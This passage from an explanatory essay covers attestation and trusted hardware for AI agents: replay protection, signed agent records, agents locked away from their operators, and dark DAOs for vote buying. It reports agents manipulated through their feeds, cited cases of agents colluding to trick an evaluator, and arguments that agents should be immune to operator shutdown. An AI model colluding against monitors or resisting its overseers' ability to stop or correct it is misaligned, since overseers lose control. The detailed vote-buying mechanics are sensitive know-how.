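| 15:00 | The host holds back the latest flour price for an hour | No |
| 17:00 | The mill restarts B with yesterday's notes and without the add-on | It would reveal a new key, but not that the notes were old |

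The bakery's 9:00 quote predates most of these events. If the bakery waits until 18:00 to request another, that quote will not show the add-on either, because the restart cleared the registers. The new key is then the only sign that anything happened. If the bakery accepts the new key without asking why it changed, it has lost the record of the offers B made between 10:00 and 17:00.

### Recording more and asking more often

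B can fix the 7:00 problem simply by hashing every file before using it, but deciding which hashes to accept is difficult. The mill may change its discounts daily for good reasons, and each change produces a hash the bakery hasn't seen before. B could instead treat the file as hostile input and accept only a list of percentages within agreed limits, much as Meta restricted its settings. An update to B's code needs more care, because whoever can install updates can replace the whole agent.

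Repeated challenges reveal the 10:00 change in time. Since a quote takes only about a tenth of a second, the bakery can ask for one with every important offer and require a hash of the offer in the 64 bytes. It should also insist on the same key throughout, so that a restart always leads to a new check. But asking more often doesn't help with the discount file or the web page, because B never recorded them and a quote can show only what B recorded.

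Control-flow attestation targets intruders like the one at 13:00. Hardware, or extra code inside the program, records the program's jumps and function calls, and a verifier checks whether the original code allows that path. An intruder who makes the web library run its instructions in an order the code doesn't allow leaves evidence in this record. But recording every jump slows the program down, and an intruder who changes only a number in memory, such as the mill's lowest price, may leave a path the code allows.

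This method is of little use for the model itself, because a neural network carries out almost the same sequence of operations whether it is writing a fair offer or a dishonest one. The method suits the gate better, since the gate has few possible paths. But if someone has proved the gate free of memory errors, there is less need to watch for them.

### Keeping old state from coming back

To stop the mill from restoring an old Q, the gate needs a counter that can only go up, kept where the mill can't reset it. The counter could be kept in a security chip, in a group of enclaves run by other operators, or on a blockchain.

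1. It raises the counter by one and checks that the new value is exactly one more than the number it last saved.
2. It saves the new Q together with the counter's value.
3. It releases the signature.

When the gate restarts, it refuses any file whose number differs from the counter, so the old file with Q = 340 no longer works. The check in step 1 catches a second gate launched from the same file, because the two gates share a counter and the slower one detects that the counter has moved too far.

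The gate has to advance the counter before it saves the file. Otherwise, the mill could propose a one-tonne sale and cut the power after the save but before the counter moved. The mill would then have a file with Q = 341 and the next number. It could restart from the old file, sell all 60 remaining tonnes under that same number, and then restore the file with Q = 341.

Even in the safe order, if the power fails between steps 1 and 2, no saved file matches the counter and the gate can't restart. The two firms need to agree in advance how to recover, because if the mill alone controlled recovery, it could restore the old state. They could avoid this by recording a hash of each new state on a blockchain before the gate signs, but every sale would then have to wait for the blockchain.

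### Signed records and TRACE

To cover events that a quote doesn't show, B can keep a signed record of what it reads and does. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a standard format for recording agents' conversations. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a broader effort that the company OPAQUE developed with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026) took over its governance in August 2026.

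A TRACE record combines several kinds of evidence under one signature. According to PyPI's *TRACE v0.1*, the page for an early version of the software, these include:

- the model's name, version and a hash of its weights
- the enclave's measurement
- a hash of the policy that limits the agent, and whether the software enforces it
- a hash of the agent's exchanges with its tools, and the number of calls
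- information about how the developers built the software.

Such a record would help the bakery with the web page at 11:00. If B's software logs every page it reads, the mill can't later remove the page from the log without changing the hash. The bakery still needs the log itself to find the hidden instructions. If the mill wants to keep parts of the log secret, an auditor could read it for both firms.

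Each field is only as reliable as the software that fills it in. The sample record on the PyPI page contains a hash of the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights Anthropic does not publish. An operator who uses that model over the internet can't compute the hash and would have to copy it from somebody else. The enclave's signature would then show only that the operator supplied that value. If an open-weight model runs inside the enclave, the measured software can compute the hash from the weights file.

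The record of tool calls also has to be complete. The open-source program cMCP runs the policy check inside an enclave and signs a record of each call made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. If B can reach the internet another way, calls made that way will be missing from the record. The bakery should therefore check that the measured software blocks every other route. The Agentic AI Foundation also cautions that this evidence doesn't establish that the policy is the right one.

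TRACE is too new for anyone to know how well it works in practice. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems download packages too, so the count is weak evidence of use.

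## Whether an agent can prove that its operator does not control it

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) mentions developers who impersonated their own AI agents for money, and others alleged to have manipulated their agents' messages to advertise tokens or approve salary payments. An employee of the mill could similarly deceive the bakery by reading its messages and typing B's replies.

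On a private channel, the bakery can guard against this by accepting only messages signed with the key in B's quote, provided that B's source code shows that the enclave never signs text that somebody gives it. The problem is harder when an agent uses accounts on other companies' services, such as email or social media, because somebody has usually seen the password and cannot prove that they have forgotten it.

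### Handing an account to an enclave

Whether an operator controls an agent came to matter financially with Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the researcher Andy Ayrey launched on Twitter (now X) in June 2024. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) recounts that the chatbot received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and that a token its fans created reached a value of $1 billion. But according to Nous Research, an AI company, a person had to copy the chatbot's replies into X by hand, so its followers couldn't tell which posts were the chatbot's.

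Nous Research and members of Flashbots' Teleport team tried to remove this doubt with tee_hee_he, an agent they launched on 29 October 2024. It ran in a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX, posted to X every 30 minutes and had its own Ethereum wallet. The team transferred the accounts to the enclave as follows.

1. The developers gave the enclave the address and password of an account at Cock.li, an email provider that allows accounts without any means of recovery.
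2. The enclave opened a browser, confirmed that the email account had no recovery options, and replaced its password with one generated inside the enclave.
3. It logged in to the X account, changed that password in the same way, and made the Cock.li address the account's contact address.
4. It deleted any linked phone number, disconnected all other apps and logged out every existing session.
5. It obtained an access token, which let the agent's software read and post without using the browser.

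The email account had to come first because anyone who can read an account's email can usually reset its password. The fourth step removed the remaining ways a developer might still have had access, through a laptop that was still logged in or an app with permission to post. *TEE-enabled Social Games*, a post on Flashbots' forum, explains that the owner of such an app keeps the raw access token and can go on using it after the one post the user agreed to.

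The wallet was much simpler because whoever knows an Ethereum private key controls the money, and no company can reset the key. The enclave generated a new key and never released it, so there were no earlier owners to remove. Nous Research points out that the agent could also have signed each post with this key, so that readers could ignore unsigned ones. A signature would have proved that the agent wrote a post even if someone else also had access to the X account, although that person could still have deleted the post.

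Nous Research's claim that only trusted hardware can provide this kind of exclusive ownership is too strong for wallets, because several operators can split a key so that none of them can sign alone. They could still sign together if they colluded, and splitting does not carry over directly to ordinary websites, which require one complete password.

### What an outsider could check

Right after changing the X password, the enclave requested a quote and put the account's name in the bytes it controlled. Any program can put any name there, so the quote was evidence only to someone who had read the source code and confirmed that the program writes the name after locking everyone else out.

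Phala, the company behind the Dstack software that ran the enclave, published instructions for checking the quote. An outsider had to confirm that the hardware was genuine, that the machine started from the published system image, that this image had no back door, and that it loaded only the agent's program. One run-time register combined three hashes, including the hash of the configuration file that named the program.

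The evidence was incomplete, partly because outsiders could not yet reproduce the system image exactly from its source. In the quote that Phala decoded, two of the registers meant to identify the kernel and start-up files also contained only zeros. The software had recorded nothing in them, so evidence about the kernel had to come from other measurements.

The configuration file was a bigger problem, because it contained passwords for outside services and the team couldn't publish it. Phala instead offered a zero-knowledge proof that a file with the measured hash contained the line naming the published program. The proof checked only that line, but the same kind of file also sets start-up options, and the auditors of WhatsApp's system found that such a setting could load extra code. If the agent's program took the address of its language model from the hidden part, the developers could have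 directed it to a server where a person typed the replies. There is no evidence that they did, but the proof could not rule it out.

The proof also covered only the first seven days after launch. The program then printed the account's credentials to a log so that the developers could recover the account or give it to a new agent. A quote from the first day would still have had a valid signature on the eighth, when the developers could post as they liked. If the program relied on the host's clock, a dishonest host could have triggered the release early. A later paper, *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), accurately describes the developers as locked out only during the run.

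Phala itself overstated what the quote proved. Someone created a token called $TEE 34 minutes after the developers announced the agent, and its total value reached $45 million. Phala wrote that the attestation data made it easy to verify that the agent had no link to the token. The source code could show that the agent had no instructions to create a token, but no quote can show who owned $TEE or whether its owners knew the developers.

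### The ways left to control it

Even a perfect version of this proof would cover only access to the agent's secrets. Other people could still influence the agent or its accounts.

| Means of control | Position in the 2024 experiment | Could a quote rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Account recovery by the platform | X and Cock.li kept control of their own systems | No |
| A model hosted elsewhere | The agent got its replies through OpenRouter, an outside service | Yes, if the model runs in an attested enclave |
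| The developers' choice of prompt | The developers set the agent up | No, but it can identify the prompt for outsiders to read |
| Upgrade rights | Administrators could not log in to the virtual machine | Yes, if the measured code allows no upgrades |
| Messages that steer the agent | The agent's token let it read posts and private messages | No |
| Switching off the host | The developers could unplug the one machine it ran on | No |

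The platform's power is the hardest to remove. In November 2025, X extended its attestation checks to password resets. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that this change, made entirely on X's servers, locked out people trying to sign in with unofficial apps. An agent that changes its password through a scripted browser depends on the same servers. The enclave could run its own email server, as Nous Research considered, but whoever controls the domain name could redirect the mail. Nous Research hopes that platforms will run part of their login systems in enclaves. X could then prove that its staff had not reset the agent's password, though it could still close the account.

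When the model runs on an outside service, the agent can at least prove what the service sent. Grigor and colleagues use Web Proofs for this. A third party, the notary, takes part in the encrypted connection, so the agent's host can't invent the service's reply. In their tests, this typically took less than three times as long as an ordinary request. But a Web Proof establishes only that the reply came from the service, which could have substituted another model or a person. Running an open-weight model on a confidential GPU avoids having to trust the service.

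A developer who controls the prompt can steer the agent's posts without having the account password. For example, an instruction to recommend a certain token on Fridays would produce posts that the agent really wrote. Readers can spot such an instruction if the prompt is public and covered by the measurement. Instructions that the developer sends later from an anonymous account are harder to spot, because the agent has to read messages from strangers to be useful. A log of everything the agent read could expose this steering afterwards.

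Control over upgrades is easier to check, because software sets the rule for who can make them. A developer at a cloud company told Hu and colleagues that its key-management system can give this control to one key, a group of keyholders or a vote on a blockchain. The bakery can read the rule if B's measured code enforces it. If a separate key-management service enforces it, the bakery has to check that service as well. If an agent's developer holds the only upgrade key, the developer can end the agent's independence at any time.

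An operator that can switch off a host can also delay its messages. Suppose the bakery offers to buy 60 tonnes at $450 a tonne and leaves the offer open all day. B accepts at 10:00, but the mill holds back the message until 17:00. If the market price has risen to $480, the mill drops the message and sells elsewhere for $1,800 more. If the price has fallen, the mill delivers B's genuine, signed acceptance. The mill can do this without reading the message. The bakery can limit the damage by making its offers expire within minutes.

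For this reason, Grigor and colleagues distinguish authentication from independence. Authentication means that every output the bakery receives came from the stated agent. Independence would also require that the host can't significantly influence the agent by suppressing outputs, manipulating their timing or exploiting hidden channels. They achieve only authentication and leave independence to future work. Similarly, Allen and colleagues argue that owning a wallet doesn't free an agent from an operator who can shut down the model or server it runs on.

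### Later claims of independence

Most agents sold as autonomous have had weaker protection than the 2024 experiment had. Grigor and colleagues reviewed seven platforms and found none that made agents fully independent of their hosts. The operator controlled execution on four of them (GAME, FetchAI, SingularityNET and Cainam Ventures). ElizaOS, 0G and Olas offered partial or optional protection. ElizaOS could run in Phala's enclaves, but by default its users had to trust the host.

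Spore.fun, a contest created by Marvin Tong of Phala in which enclave-hosted agents issue tokens and breed, went furthest in removing operator control. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) treats it as an experiment in open-ended evolution, the continual appearance of new forms that earlier, closed simulations failed to sustain. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) calls its design nearly as independent as possible, because even the developers can't read an agent's keys or terminate it.

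Other evidence suggests this description is exaggerated. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent could have two children once its token's total value reached $500,000, and the token's holders voted on the children's characteristics and purpose. People therefore still steered the agents, although no single person did. A developer who worked on the system told Hu and colleagues that it also had a kill switch, which stopped an agent if its token's value fell for two weeks. Large holders could presumably trigger it by selling.

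The same developer described an attack that no enclave could have prevented, because it came through messages the agent was supposed to read. Attackers filled the agent's X feed with posts about "Betty's token" until the agent believed that it owned the token.

Freysa, another agent, controlled a pool of prize money, and people competed to persuade it to pay out. Hu and Rong regard it as sovereign over that money because nobody could override its decision except by persuading it. That exception matters to a counterpart because if strangers can talk an agent into paying, its developers, who know its prompt and model best, can presumably do so too.

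Commercial claims have since become bolder. EigenCloud's *The sovereign AI agent era is here* advertises "zero trust required" above a list that includes Sovra, a cartoonist agent that earns money for its own survival. The same entry credits human contributors with helping improve Sovra, so at least some people can influence what it becomes. Navir's developers claim that it rents servers around the world and redeploys itself whenever one fails, according to a description reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Sovereignty in Machine Intelligence*. Navir would then no longer depend on a single machine that someone could unplug, but this would not show who holds its keys. Each new server would have to prove that it was running the right enclave before receiving them.

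Grigor and colleagues claim less for their own trading agent, VeriTrade, and give better evidence. VeriTrade produces a proof for each investment decision, using Web Proofs for private connections and an enclave for public data such as prices. A customer can check that the stated agent made a decision, but not that the host delivered every decision on time.

### The case for locking the operator out

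Program equilibrium gives the clearest reason to want an agent to be independent of its operator. If the mill can override B's move in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the bakery has to treat B's promise as the mill's own, and cooperation fails.

Builders of such agents describe the benefit as protection against theft and corruption. Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had deployed them and analysed ten public talks. One interviewee said that investors trust an agent that holds its own keys because no human can suddenly sell off its tokens. Others valued agents that would carry out a community's spending rules without bribery, or resist censorship. The sample is largely people who build or sell these systems, so it is good evidence of their motives but not of whether the benefits materialise.

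Ritual's *TEEs as the Execution Layer of Autonomous Intelligence* goes further and calls the transfer of keys from people to agents "emancipation". It argues that an agent should be able to keep its memory, money and computing power without depending on an owner or on a service that can withdraw access. But it also insists on a way to revoke compromised agents, because "a measured system that cannot be deprecated is not a secure system." Somebody therefore still has to decide which agents to revoke, even in one of the most ambitious versions of the idea.

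### The case against

Critics object that the operator is often the only person who can correct a mistake. Hu and colleagues describe a paradox in which people put a language model in an enclave because they don't trust humans, but the model can also invent facts, pursue harmful goals or be misled by false messages. If the agent that was misled about Betty's token had been managing a pension fund, its lack of a human override would have been a serious defect.

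Holding someone responsible for harm the agent causes is a separate problem. *Sovereign Agents* examines the layers an agent depends on, from internet cables and blockchains to enclaves, and finds that each provider can reasonably disclaim responsibility for what runs above it. The host can't see inside the enclave, and nobody can sue the agent because it isn't a legal person. Werbach argues in *Agents, Inc* that existing law can't solve this problem alone, because it works only if people can identify a responsible actor, trace what caused the harm, establish who gave the agent authority and, where the risks are large, find money to pay for the harm.

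The fear that nobody could stop such an agent is less convincing for those built so far. Another of Hu and colleagues' interviewees said that most would collapse if someone cut off their data or their access to outside services, and the 2024 experiment ran on one machine. But in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say that agents could soon sustain and extend their own operation without human involvement. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* predicts that some of them will spread their weights over many places and pay for their own computing. It adds that such an agent need not be rogue, since it might support itself by providing honest services. Even so, critics can object that nobody could intervene if the agent changed.

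### Giving up some powers and keeping others

Hu and colleagues argue that a kill switch defeats the purpose of an agent that needs no trusted human, because it preserves central control. This is true of a switch that gives its holder the agent's keys, but not of one that only stops the agent. The bakery mainly fears that the mill will speak as B or take back B's promises. The mill can do neither with a stop switch if the money at stake is in a blockchain contract that the switch doesn't affect. The mill could still stop B whenever a deal became unfavorable to the mill, so the contract should pay the bakery a deposit if B fails to complete a deal.

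Upgrades need stricter limits, since a new version of B could do anything the old one could. The mill could announce each upgrade seven days in advance and let the old version finish its existing deals. The bakery would then have time to read the new code or leave. For urgent faults, a group chosen by both firms could have the power to freeze B but not to sign for it. Some builders interviewed by Hu and colleagues favour similar arrangements, in which human "counselors" can veto risky actions or a group must approve a freeze. Because all these rules are code, B's quote can cover them.

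The mill can also remain legally responsible for B without being able to write its messages. One interviewee's team had not launched the token linked to its agent, but considered itself responsible because it kept the agent running. If courts made liability depend on that kind of control, developers could escape liability by locking themselves out of their agents. A rule that held whoever launched an agent responsible, and required a deposit for damages, would remove this incentive. The rule would work only while that person could be found and the deposit covered the harm.

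Proving that an agent has been stopped for good is harder than proving that one machine has been stopped. An interviewee at a cloud company said that it is technically very difficult to show that nobody will start the agent again. If an agent has copies on many servers, counterparts could require a new approval from its overseers every day. If the overseers stopped issuing approvals, these counterparts would refuse to deal with any copy, but the agent could still trade with anyone who didn't check.

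## Whether trusted hardware makes collusion enforceable

A mill that can't override its own agent can make binding promises to anyone, including its competitors. Suppose two mills can each produce flour for $400 a tonne, and the bakery will buy 400 tonnes. If the mills compete, the price is $440, and each earns $8,000 from half the order. If they agree to charge $500, each earns $20,000 and the bakery pays $24,000 more. But either mill could then secretly offer $499, win the whole order and earn $39,600.

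The mills are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the bakery wants them to defect. Courts don't enforce price-fixing agreements, so each mill would have to trust a partner that gains by cheating. Critics fear that attestation can replace this trust. The gate that protects the bakery enforces a maximum price, but a cartel's gate would enforce a minimum of $500. Both programs are equally easy to prove correct, and an attestation quote is equally good evidence that either one is running.

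A mill in the flour cartel can still cheat by phoning the bakery and selling at $499 without using the gate. In its own agreement, the bakery insists on the gate's signature because the gate protects it, but it has no reason to insist on a signature that keeps the price high. Each mill could put down a deposit, but the other mill would still have to find out about the call. Collusion is easier to enforce where nobody can act without the key, as with votes and money on a blockchain.

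### A key that will sign only one vote

Many groups on blockchains are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), in which a program holds the group's money and members vote on how to use it, usually with one vote per token. Suppose the local wheat farmers run a DAO, and the mill wants to buy votes for proposal A, which would give the mill first claim on their harvest.

*On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs*, published on Hacking Distributed in 2018 by Philip Daian, Tyler Kell, Ian Miers and Ari Juels, examines this kind of bribery. Vote buying usually fails in ordinary elections because it is mostly illegal, a secret ballot prevents the buyer from checking how anyone voted, and the seller has no guarantee of being paid. Blockchains weaken all three protections even without trusted hardware. Daian and colleagues wrote a contract that accepts people's ether, votes yes with all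 of it in an Ethereum poll, and then returns it with a bribe.

Anyone can see such a contract and count the votes it has bought, and it locks up the sellers' money until the poll ends. Key encumbrance avoids both drawbacks. It means holding a secret key in an enclave that permits only agreed uses, so the key's nominal owner does not fully control it. For a farmer who sells one vote, the rules could be as follows.

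| Request to the enclave | Who makes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sign "I vote A" in this election | The mill | Signs |
| Sign any other vote in this election | Anyone | Refuses |
| Sign a payment | The farmer | Signs |
| Sign a payment | The mill | Refuses |
| Reveal the key | Anyone | Refuses |

As with the wallet in the 2024 experiment, the enclave has to generate the key itself so that the farmer never sees it. She then transfers her tokens to the new key. The mill gets a vote it can rely on, and the farmer can still spend her tokens, although she loses the bribe if she moves them before the vote.

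If the key exists in only one enclave, the farmer can still switch that enclave off. Kelkar, Babel and colleagues point out in *Complete Knowledge* that the buyer then knows only that either the vote will go its way or nobody will cast it. Keeping the key in a network of enclaves solves this.

Encumbrance also defeats voting systems designed to resist bribery. One such system, MACI, lets voters secretly replace their voting keys, so a buyer can't tell whether the vote it paid for will count. An enclave programmed not to sign the replacement removes that doubt.

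### How a dark DAO pays its members

Daian and colleagues gave the name "dark DAO" to a cartel that buys votes in secret through many such wallets. Both sides use attestation.

1. The farmer runs the wallet in an enclave. Its quote shows the buyer's side that the wallet will vote as agreed, and the wallet proves how many tokens it holds.
2. The buyer's side is also a program, running on a network of enclaves. Its quote shows the farmer that the program will pay everyone who keeps the agreement. A blockchain contract can hold the money, so the mill can't withdraw it.
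3. When a preset condition is met, the wallet signs the vote and sends a receipt.
4. The buyer's enclaves list the farmers who have neither changed their votes nor moved their tokens. They hash the list down to a single number and publish that number on the blockchain.
5. Each farmer claims the bribe by proving that her entry is on the list. Even with a million farmers, this proof needs only about 20 hashes.

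The mill doesn't have to know how many farmers have joined. The enclaves keep the count in protected memory, and the measured program never releases it, even to a mill that wrote the program. The number of tokens that triggers the attack can stay secret in the same way, for example if the program picks it at random after launch.

If the cartel never reaches its threshold, it does nothing and leaves no trace, and if it reaches the threshold, the votes it bought look like any others. Someone who expects to lose an election could exploit this secrecy by running a dark DAO for the other side and then exposing it to discredit the result. A dark DAO could also tell its members to bet against a currency it was about to attack. Members could check that the signal was genuine but could also make convincing fakes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a leaked signal was real.

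A dark DAO probably can't hide its existence, because it has to advertise to recruit strangers. An investigator could join under a false name and learn what the DAO pays for, but not how large it is.

In 2018 Daian and colleagues saw two main obstacles to a vote-buying cartel that relied on SGX. Intel had to license SGX programs and was unlikely to approve the cartel's, and hardware flaws could expose the cartel. A member who could forge an attestation quote could also take the bribe and vote the other way.

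### The first working versions

Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (*DAO Decentralization*, 2023) built the first working dark DAO, a prototype that buys votes in Ethereum DAOs. It runs on Oasis Sapphire, a separate blockchain whose programs run inside SGX enclaves. Using a general-purpose platform presumably also gets around the licence, since Intel doesn't review each program that runs there. A second version, Dark DAO Lite, is easier to use but less private.

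Daian and colleagues also modelled the price of votes. If a voter gains u dollars from one result and loses u from the other, changing her vote costs slightly more than 2u. With 10,000 farmers who hold equal numbers of tokens and each have $2 at stake, the mill could guarantee a majority for about $20,000 by paying 5,001 of them just over $4 each. The real price may be lower, because the mill in the model compensates each farmer as if her vote decided the election. Daian and colleagues expect small voters to sell for little because such voters think their votes don't matter.

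The mill may also need fewer votes than this. A bloc with 12.6% of all tokens can defeat a proposal that other voters favour two to one if the holders of half of all tokens don't vote.

Under the model, the risk of mass bribery also rises as a DAO becomes more decentralised. A briber can approach a few large holders directly, but swaying a vote decided by small holders takes thousands of deals with strangers, which a dark DAO makes possible. DAOs held more than $17 billion in November 2023, but large holders still dominated many of them, so Austgen and colleagues called dark DAOs a realistic future threat rather than a current one.

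### Renting out an identity

A key can control more than votes. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) presents a wallet platform that attaches such rules to any use of a key. Several people can then rent, share or pool an account that everyone else believes has one owner, without leaving a direct trace on the blockchain.

Renting out accounts this way undermines many systems that treat one account as one person. Some tokens are temporarily locked so that early investors can't sell them, but an investor could sell the use of the whole account. "Soulbound" tokens, which are meant to stay with one person like a diploma, could be rented out. In quadratic voting, n votes cost n² credits to make it expensive for one person to buy influence. Ten votes from one account cost 100 credits, but one vote from each of ten rented accounts costs 10 credits in total.

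The platform also has beneficial uses. A group can keep its treasury in what looks like an ordinary account while the enclave enforces the members' decisions. This is more private and cheaper than voting on the blockchain. Encumbrance can also help against dusting, in which someone sends tiny amounts of tainted money to a stranger's account to cast suspicion on its owner. The owner can show that the key will never spend that money. The agents in the previous section that hold their own passwords and wallets also depend on encumbrance.

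### Proving that a person really holds a key

The main defence is a proof of complete knowledge, which shows that somebody can use a key for any purpose. An ordinary proof that a person knows a key isn't enough, because the farmer's enclave can answer the verifier's questions for her. Kelkar and colleagues also require the key to pass through a place where somebody can read it, and they give two ways to do this.

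The first method uses an enclave to show that the farmer's key is not hidden from her in another enclave. She gives the unencrypted key to a small program in the enclave, which checks it, and an attestation quote shows that the program received the key unencrypted. The method assumes that nobody can run one enclave inside another. Otherwise, an outer enclave could give the program the key without letting the farmer see it. Someone with a stolen attestation key could also fake the proof.

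The second uses Bitcoin mining chips, which compute hashes about a million times faster than an ordinary processor and accept only unencrypted input. It builds on a standard proof of knowledge. The farmer chooses a secret number k and publishes gᵏ, where g is a public constant. For a challenge c, she answers

s = k + cx,

where x is her private key and the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a fixed number. One answer reveals nothing about x because k is secret. But anyone who sees answers s and s′ to two different challenges c and c′, with the same k, can compute

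x = (s − s′)/(c − c′).

The farmer has to find an answer and a filler number that together hash to a value below a target. The rules limit how many fillers she can try with each answer, so over several rounds she almost certainly has to send the chip more than one answer for the same k. The verifier sees only the successful answer in each round, but anyone who watches the chip's input can work out the key.

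A time limit prevents her from using slower enclaves instead. If a chip or a group of processors computes Q hashes a second, and each hash has one chance in d of success, the chance of success in t seconds is about

1 − e^(−Qt/d).

Kelkar and colleagues give an example with t = 5, d = 10¹⁴ and a powerful miner that computes 154 trillion hashes a second. The miner succeeds in more than 99.9% of rounds, while ten thousand processors running enclaves succeed in about 3.5%. If passing requires success in at least six of ten rounds, the processors would pass about once in 2.8 million attempts.

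An old miner that cost about $100 is also fast enough, though it needs more rounds. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas, and the whole procedure uses about 8.1 million gas, or roughly $126 at October 2023 prices. Austgen and colleagues put the cost of another version, which uses a phone's secure hardware, at about 1.5 million gas, or $23 at the same prices. Either is expensive for a farmer whose vote is worth $4, but she needs only one proof for each key. A public registry can record the result permanently, because nobody can undo the fact that somebody has had access to the key.

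*SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) reduces the number of hashes by making the prover compute them one after another. This especially slows a group that has split the key among its members, because they have to exchange messages at each step. Honest users might then need only standard hardware. A variant that also requires a lot of memory protects better against enclaves.

### What the defence leaves open

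A farmer who proves she has complete knowledge of her key can still sell her vote. If votes are public, the mill can pay her after she votes. The proof helps most when votes are secret and voters can change them, because a farmer who has the key can take the bribe and then vote again. It helps less in systems that protect voters by giving them fake keys to show to bribers, since an enclave can still reveal to the briber which key is real.

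The proof also shows only that somebody, possibly the mining chip's owner, could have copied the key, though few farmers would let a stranger see a key that controls their money. If the mill could detect which farmers had copied their keys, it could pay only those who hadn't. Kelkar and colleagues assume that it can't, and they think a practical detection method is unlikely. Future wallets that let owners change keys would create another gap, because an account could pass the test and then switch to an encumbered key.

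The evidence so far is mostly about whether these systems can work, rather than how much people use them. Kelkar and colleagues describe only their own deployments, including a registry and an example proof on Ethereum. The dark DAOs of 2023 were prototypes, and the work on Liquefaction included a trial with a Flashbots soulbound token. None of this shows how common vote buying is, and a successful dark DAO would be hard to find by design.

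### How much agents need to know to collude

Software agents might collude without a market in keys if they know enough about each other. Suppose the bakery has two agents check each other's work and rewards each for reporting the other's faults. Each gains by reporting, but both do better if neither reports than if both do. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation between the agents is collusion against the bakery.

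Duclaux and colleagues tested how such cooperation depends on what the agents can observe. They used the same eight programs and payoffs as in their simulated populations, including the proof-based DUPOC. But instead of the opponent's code, each program now received a set of probabilities for which of the eight it was facing. The experiment varied two quantities:

- **Transparency, t**, is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. At t = 0 a program learns nothing, and at t = 1 it knows exactly which program it faces. The researchers tested 101 levels.
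- **Caution, α**, is how sure a program has to be. It cooperates only if the programs it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least α. The researchers tested nine levels.

The researchers also used two kinds of signal. With behavioural signals, two programs are hard to tell apart if they act alike against most opponents, and with syntactic signals, they are hard to tell apart if their code is similar. The researchers worked out the equilibria and repeated the population simulations for each kind of signal at each of the 909 combinations.

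With behavioural signals and α = 0.8, cooperation appeared suddenly as t increased. At t = 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At t = 0.48, there was also a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more information.

| Caution | Lowest transparency for full cooperation, behavioural signals | Same, syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
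| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency where behavioural signals led to endless cycles of partial cooperation. The outcomes of some matches depend on the unsolved problem about proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption about those matches, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

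An attestation quote would raise t to 1 in this experiment, even without source code, because each of the eight known programs has its own measurement. This would help the bakery when A and B are bargaining but hurt it when one agent is supposed to report the other. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that designers of oversight systems should control what agents can learn about each other.

They describe their programs as toys, and they expect the same effect in large language models but have not shown it. They also leave open the theoretical question of whether more transparency always helps cooperation. Some collusion may not need attestation. Duclaux and colleagues cite 2026 reports by OpenAI and the evaluation organization METR of agents that worked together to trick an evaluator, with some ending their own runs to get information for others. Attestation would presumably matter more between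 agents from different developers, which have less reason to expect similar behaviour from each other.

### Whether a rule could separate good agreements from bad

Inspecting the program alone can't show whether it is being used for collusion. A gate that refuses to sell below $500 is harmless if one mill uses it to reassure its bank that it won't sell at a loss, but the same gate is part of a cartel if both mills have agreed to use it. The harm depends on who else has made the same promise and who pays for it, and neither fact is in the code.

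Chip makers could refuse to run known cartel software, as Daian and colleagues expected Intel to do. But this would leave a few companies to judge everyone's agreements, and they can't see the individual programs running on a general-purpose platform such as Sapphire.

Rules work better when they apply at the place where a promise takes effect. The farmers' DAO could require proof of complete knowledge for keys that vote but not for keys that only hold money. This would block dark DAOs while still allowing private treasuries. It would also exclude any honest agent whose operator can't read its key, since such an agent can't give the proof. The farmers might reasonably accept that for votes, but the bakery should not require the proof of B, whose promises are credible because its operator can't read its key.

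The agents that check each other's work need a different rule. The bakery could have their enclaves send quotes to its own auditor and block them from exchanging quotes with each other. This would work only if the agents had no other way to recognise each other, such as a shared writing style.

To detect cartels between firms, a competition authority could require companies to keep their agents' source code and a commitment to their private instructions, and could audit both later. The audit should cover the instructions because a mill could put the $500 minimum there instead of in the measured code. Honest firms would bear most of the cost of this rule, and a cartel could evade it by using a second, undeclared agent.

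Attestation also produces evidence against the people who use it to collude. To trust each other's gates, the two mills must exchange quotes, which are signed records that a court can also check. If an endorsement names a machine's owner, that mill will find it hard to deny taking part. Many competition authorities waive the fine for the first cartel member to confess, so each mill would have a reason to report the other and a signed quote to use as evidence. The mills could reduce this risk by using anonymous signatures or by letting only their enclaves see the quotes.
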